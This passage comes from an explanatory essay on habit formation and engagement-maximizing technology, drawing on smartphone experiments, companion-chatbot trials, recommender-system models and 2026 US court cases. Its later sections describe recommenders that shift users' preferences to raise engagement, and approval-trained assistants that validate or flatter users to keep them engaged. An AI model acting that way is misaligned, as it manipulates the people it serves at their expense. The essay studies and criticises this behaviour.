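Allcott and colleagues did not observe any participant making this long-run adjustment, and their experiment gives some reason to doubt it. If a shrinking stock were adding to the effect of the limits, the effect should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. They suggest that motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to prices and to self-control tools. However, they tried many other assumptions, and most gave figures above 31 percent. Unlike the 22 minutes, which is the measured effect of the limits, the 48 minutes depends on habit working the same way in both halves of the experiment.

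### What the overuse costs

About 42 percent of participants said they used their smartphones the right amount, and most thought the phone made their lives better, although 19 percent thought it made their lives worse. The model also implies that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

Reducing use improved well-being only slightly. The bonus raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limit tool raised it by 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero. The gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reviews other trials that cut social media use and found effects of similar size. Four weeks without Facebook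 improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and a later trial in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for a further five weeks found an improvement of about 0.05. An effect of 0.09 is roughly a quarter to two fifths of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy.

The loss in money is also modest for each person. The bonus put a price of $2.50 an hour on use and cut it by 56 minutes a day, so a cut of 24 minutes corresponds to a temptation worth about $1.09 an hour. Judged by what people wanted in advance, the loss rises from almost nothing for the first minute of overuse to a rate of $1.09 an hour for the last, so it averages half that rate. Over 24 minutes, this comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 in three weeks. In their 2026 paper, Allcott and colleagues multiply this by 254 million American users and get $20.3 billion a year. They compare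 this with estimates that individual platforms provide $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They also stress that habit formation alone need not harm anyone, since it can reflect learning or investment.

These figures are reasonable evidence that social media is worth something to its users, but the two sides of the comparison are not equally reliable. The $20.3 billion leaves out whatever the habit does to people over the years. Consumer surplus is inferred from choices, and someone with a large stock of past use may demand more money to give up an app whether or not the habit has been good for them. Other people's use also distorts these choices, since users who would prefer that a platform did not exist may still join to avoid being left out. The 2026 paper cites work by the economist Leonardo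 Bursztyn and others, who found that the benefit to users becomes an overall loss once one counts the harm to nonusers.

The experiment is also getting old. It took place at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when 88 percent of participants said they were using their phones more than before, and before short-video feeds spread across the major platforms. The participants were paid volunteers with Android phones, aged 18 to 64. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults raises the estimated effect of self-control problems, but it provides no evidence about children.

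### Trials of chatbots

Researchers have not yet repeated the whole experiment with chatbots. They have mostly assigned people to different kinds of conversation and then asked how they felt.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly varied whether participants typed, heard a neutral voice or heard an engaging one, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on these measures in every group. Everyone received the same $100 for completing the study, according to its companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional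 Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so the heavier use was voluntary and realistically reflects demand. But it is weak evidence that use caused the worse outcomes, because people who are already lonely or dependent may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of using one compared with not using one.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did find that the kind of chatbot made a difference. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, talked about themselves and expressed a personal interest in the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday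 for four weeks, about either emotional matters or politics.

Kirk and colleagues looked for a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet the warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when the conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster over the month than with the cold versions. The warm versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points, but had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health.

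About 23 percent of all participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so the comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had a warm version and also talked about emotional matters.

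This worrying pattern is consistent with Becker and Murphy's model, in which a growing stock of past consumption can lower a person's enjoyment while raising the desire for more. But it does not establish addiction in their sense, because the researchers fixed the amount of conversation and so could not see whether people who had talked more went on to talk more. The only behavior measured directly, rather than self-reported, was whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. About 44 percent did, with no significant overall difference between warm and cold versions. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single one, but they had not been randomly assigned to those two groups.

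In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) measured whether people kept using a chatbot after a trial ended. They assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of 65 respondents from the chatbot group had kept using Replika, while 40 of 65 from the games group had kept playing. Replika was evidently less habit-forming than the word games for people who had not sought it out. People who seek out a companion chatbot may respond differently, and the trial was too small to show much about a susceptible minority. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues with 149 participants,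 in which those who used a chatbot for emotional conversations became more attached to it but not more dependent.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also reported more daily social interaction and no significant change in time spent working. Using the assistants therefore seems to have harmed users socially. If their earlier use had still been the best plan available to them, giving it up should have left them worse off overall. It may have done so, since the assistants could have been useful in ways that a loneliness scale does not capture.

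Calling any of this clinical addiction would be premature. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that the studies do not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

None of these trials tested foresight by announcing a future reward for using a chatbot less, and none measured what users would pay for a limit on their own use. The closest result to a test of foresight comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial, where sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They could anticipate the loss, but the length of each conversation was already set, so they had little chance to prepare by talking less.

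## Models of systems that maximize engagement and change what users want

A company that cites heavy use as proof that its product is good for people assumes that users know what the habit will do to them, that they make consistent plans and keep them, that they can leave, and that the amount they use the product shows how much they benefit. In the social media experiment, users made only 12 percent of the predicted advance cut in use, and 31 percent of use was attributed to self-control problems. These results cast doubt on users' foresight and consistency. But even users who foresee the habit's effects, keep their plans and are free to leave can spend more time on a product that is worse for them.

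In Becker and Murphy's model, the consumer decides how much to use of a good whose properties are fixed. A platform, however, controls how habit-forming its feed is, because it chooses what each user sees and can keep testing what brings them back. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who can bioengineer potato chips to make guests eat as many as possible.

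The feed is also free, so apart from the user's time, its full price consists entirely of future harm, which affects the user's choice only if the user foresees it. By contrast, the price of a pack of cigarettes affects even a smoker who ignores the future.

### Two feeds

The following two-day example is an illustration with made-up numbers. Someone spends x hours a day on a feed, and s is the number of hours they spent on it the day before (zero on day one). Their utility each day is

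(2 + ζs)x − x²/2 − γs

where ζ measures how much yesterday's use adds to the value of an hour today, and γ measures the harm that yesterday's use does whatever the person does today. Feed N forms no habit, so both are zero. Feed H has ζ = 0.5.

| Feed | User | Hours on day one | Hours on day two | Total hours | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Any | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| H, γ = 1.6 | Fully rational | 1.87 | 2.93 | 4.8 | 3.31 |
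| H, γ = 2.2 | Fully rational | 1.07 | 2.53 | 3.6 | 2.43 |
| H, γ = 2.2 | Ignores the habit | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.10 |

When γ is between about 1.27 and 2, Becker and Murphy's ideal consumer spends more time on feed H than on feed N and is worse off, despite making no mistake. At a γ of 1.6, the consumer spends 20 percent more time on H. Use on day one makes an additional hour on day two more valuable but lowers the consumer's total utility, and time spent reflects only the value of an additional hour.

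When γ is above 2, the habit is so harmful that a rational user spends less time on H than on N, so a company that maximizes hours would choose N. Foresight therefore gives users some protection against the most harmful habits. A user who ignores the habit lacks this protection, because they spend 5 hours on H however large γ is.

Nothing a user does on day two can change the harm from day one, so that harm doesn't affect how long they stay. It can affect behavior only on day one, if the user looks ahead. If most people look ahead as little as the participants in the social media experiment did, records of use contain very little information about how the habit harms them.

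An informed choice between the feeds would show which one is better for the user, which hours of use do not show. A rational user who was offered both at the start, with an honest account of where each leads, would pick N. The offer has to come early, because a company that asks existing users whether they want to switch is asking people who already have the habit. Suppose the user has already spent 1.87 hours on H, with γ at 1.6, and the harm carries over to whichever feed they use next. On day two, H gives them a utility of 1.32 and N gives −0.99, so they would stay with H.

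### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Each user in this example has one set of preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues instead divide the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and study a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay.

In their model the user sees one item after another. With probability p, which they call "moreishness", an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants another with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average,

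session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in the session length is the number of items the reflective self wants to watch, and the second is the number the user watches beyond that. The reflective self foresees the extra viewing and opens the app only if the whole visit is worthwhile.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.6 and q is 0.8. With no moreishness, the user watches 5 items on average and utility is 3. If the platform raises p to 0.5, the user watches 6 items and utility falls to 2. At 0.75, the user watches 8 items and utility falls to 0. If p rises any further, the user stops opening the app. The company would see engagement climb steadily until the user quit "cold turkey". In this model, the user quits because of the platform's changes, rather than because of the user's stock as in Becker and Murphy's model.

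The platform could also have reached 8 items by leaving p at zero and raising q to 0.875, with content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. Utility would then have been 4.8. The average session is the same length in both cases, so the company cannot tell from session length whether it has made its users better off.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can leave users worse off than the best available content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the reflective self for longer while giving less value per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement is close to the best policy. Content that attracts the impulsive self may also be more valuable to the reflective one,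 in which case making the feed more moreish can help users up to a point.

The decision to open the app is better evidence than the length of the visit, because in this model people come only when they expect to gain. They must therefore be able to predict their own overuse, which participants in the social media experiment did fairly well. But the model has no stock of past consumption and, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, moreishness leaves out how past use changes later utility. Someone could therefore gain from every visit by the model's measure and still lose over a year. The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, and Schelling's examples showed that this assumption is not always safe.

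### Inferring what users would choose on reflection

Platforms can ask users whether they were happy with how they spent their time, but collect far fewer survey answers than clicks. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose combining clicks with ratings. They give each item an "enrichment" value (what the user really wants from it) and a "temptation" value (its immediate appeal). Both values affect clicks and ratings, but the method assumes that enrichment counts for more when users rate an item than when they choose one.

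Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, which are typical values in their simulation, and temptation has the remaining weight. A cat video with enrichment 2 and temptation 10 scores 8 as a choice and 4 as a rating. A documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 4 scores 5 as a choice and 7 as a rating. The user clicks on the cat video but rates the documentary higher. The system can use many such differences to estimate enrichment and temptation separately.

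The system then recommends whatever should enrich the user most, given what they would otherwise do. Someone who might otherwise gamble online gets an entertaining science program. A student who should be studying for an exam gets an informational video on large language models, because it will probably lead them to return to studying. A company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to adopt this policy.

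The method did better than other methods in simulations and in a test with real film ratings from the MovieLens website. But Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the clicks, and they assumed that the ratings measured pure enrichment, so the test could not show whether ratings track what is good for people.

An earlier proposal, *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal, Usunier and other Meta researchers, uses return visits to infer what users value. It assumes that a satisfying session raises a user's chance of returning for a long time afterward, while the effect of a session that only leaves the user wanting more fades quickly. Slow-fading effects are therefore treated as evidence of value. Under Becker and Murphy's theory, however, a harmful stock of past consumption that fades slowly would also keep bringing users back, and would be mistaken for value. Agarwal and colleagues say that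 they do not model long-term addictive behavior.

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) pairs a module that maximizes engagement with one that discourages long sessions. When both modules learned from every interaction, fewer simulated users fell into addiction-like patterns. The system avoids having to infer what users want only because its designers decided beforehand that long sessions are harmful, an assumption that would be wrong for someone watching a course of lectures.

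### Recommenders that change preferences

The proposals based on ratings and return visits treat the user's considered preferences as fixed. But a recommender can cause a preference shift, a change in what a user would choose from the same options. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* why training for long-run engagement rewards such shifts. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because people who hold them respond more strongly. A system that maximizes engagement over many steps can therefore score higher by moving users toward easier preferences and then satisfying those preferences, even if nobody intends it to.

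They demonstrated the effect in a simulation. Each user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. At each step, users drift toward preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, while still giving some weight to their current ones.

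Carroll and colleagues then measured the value of what users watched by three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the feed had shown them random items.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
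| Maximizes long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender drove users to one region of the circle and got the most engagement. The content they watched there had no value by the preferences they started with. The recommender that maximized immediate engagement moved users in the same direction but not as far, so a short planning horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

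Carroll and colleagues penalized preference shifts by training a recommender on the sum of all three measures with equal weights. It scored high by initial and natural preferences, as expected, since it was trained on them. Engagement fell by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

A real platform cannot observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from simulated users' past choices. The penalty still worked when the recommender was trained on this model's predictions. But the model relies on an assumption about how choices reflect preferences, and if that assumption left out impulses, an impulsive click would be counted as a preference. The simulation doesn't show that real recommenders behave this way, because it was set up so that shifting preferences would increase engagement.

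### Whose preferences should judge the change?

Becker and Murphy would instead say that tastes are stable and only the stock of past consumption changes. Someone who used to pick gardening videos and now picks political arguments from the same menu has the same utility function but a larger stock of political viewing. Feed H shifts preferences in this sense, since by day two the rational user wants 2.93 hours instead of 2.

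This reading lets an economist add up lifetime utility without choosing between the earlier self and the later one, because one utility function covers both. By that measure, feed H with γ at 1.6 lowers the rational user's lifetime utility by 0.69. But the calculation requires γ, the direct effect of the stock on well-being, which Allcott and colleagues could not estimate and which records of use provide little information about. An economist can also redescribe any change of values as growth in some stock, so the redescription alone cannot show that the change was harmless.

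If a user has no single utility function, someone has to choose which of the user's preferences to judge a change by. Any change that succeeds would look good by the user's later preferences, even one that completely replaced what the person cared about. If we used the initial preferences instead, every acquired taste would count as a loss, even a love of jazz that the listener is glad to have. Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that tries to keep preferences static. Their standard of "natural preferences", meaning those a user would develop with a random feed, allows some change, but it is an odd standard because no one would want to use such a feed.

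The best test for changes in what users want is probably whether they would have chosen the change in advance, had they known where each option led. This test separates the two feeds. It allows changes that people seek out, as when someone takes a course to learn to enjoy opera, and rules out those they would have refused. It works less well for changes that people can't appreciate until they have gone through them, and for children, whose preferences are still forming.

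### Assistants that train on approval

Developers of AI assistants commonly use people's judgments of answers instead of watch time. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better and infer a "reward" for each answer from the choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so if people pick A 73 percent of the time, its reward is about 1 higher. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high rewards. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, notes that this assumes people's preferences are consistent. It is revealed preference again, with approval in place of hours.

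Approval is probably a better signal than hours of use, because comparing two answers takes more thought than scrolling. Anwar and colleagues make the same assumption about ratings. But people judge an answer soon after reading it, before any habit has had its effects, so approval, like hours of use, can leave out the future part of the full price. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps a conversation going by validating the user's feelings, even though this delays progress. If training rewards approval over many conversations, Carroll and colleagues' argument also applies, because a system can score higher by making its users easier to please.

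In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots' early lead in ratings shrank over the month, and their warmth brought no measurable emotional or social benefit. A developer choosing a version by its first-session ratings would have picked a warm one. But the researchers set the warmth themselves, so the trial shows what training on early approval might favor, without showing that such training has made chatbots warmer.

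Users might try to train the assistant themselves by turning down tempting conversations. In Shirali's model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with what the system offers, and the impulsive self determines for how long. Suppose tempting conversations last 10 minutes and useful ones last 4, and the user always accepts a useful one. The user must then turn down more than 60 percent of the tempting ones for the system to get more engagement by offering useful ones. With each refusal, the user gives up whatever they would have gained from that conversation, so the strategy benefits only users who look far enough ahead. Users with shorter horizons do better to accept, and the system keeps offering them tempting conversations.

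Shirali finds that a signal that takes users a little effort, such as an extra click to reject a kind of content, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. Such a signal would be easy to add and would help people who currently have to leave to express an objection. It still requires some foresight from users and a system that responds to the signal.

### The dispute in US courts

According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

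US law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they said could lead to longer and less intentional use. Their argument resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between time the reflective self wants to spend and time spent automatically. The verdict concerns one person and does not establish that heavy use harms most users, but it could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. It also concerns the kind of user for whom the assumptions of foresight and consistent planning are least plausible. *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial over teen social media addiction* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Meta settled with the states in August, ending a separate federal trial before the jury reached a verdict.

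The same month, a federal judge in California ruled on SB 976, a state law that bars platforms from giving minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what goes into a feed is a form of free speech. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law and called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that a platform shows cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good.

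Davila was deciding whether a feed expresses the company's views, and the comparison is reasonable for that purpose. It would help the companies if it also described what a feed does to its users. If a feed only reflected interests that people already had, watching would be better evidence of what they want, and the company could say it had only supplied that. But Feed H and Carroll and colleagues' simulation show how a system can respond closely to a user's interests at every step and still change them. The companies themselves argue that a feed reflects their editorial judgment, but the more it does, the weaker its viewing figures are as evidence of what users would have chosen without it.

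The consent rule gives parents something like the advance choice between feeds N and H, if they know where each leads and the child has not already formed the habit. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, objects that teenagers have their own rights to receive what other users say. Mackey's organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made that argument to the appeals court in September. A rule that protects some teenagers from a harmful habit will also keep others from feeds that serve them well, and neither the verdict nor the ruling includes a measure of how many teenagers are in each group.

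California's attorney general told the appeals court in October that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). If he is right, these feeds do more than reflect children's existing interests.
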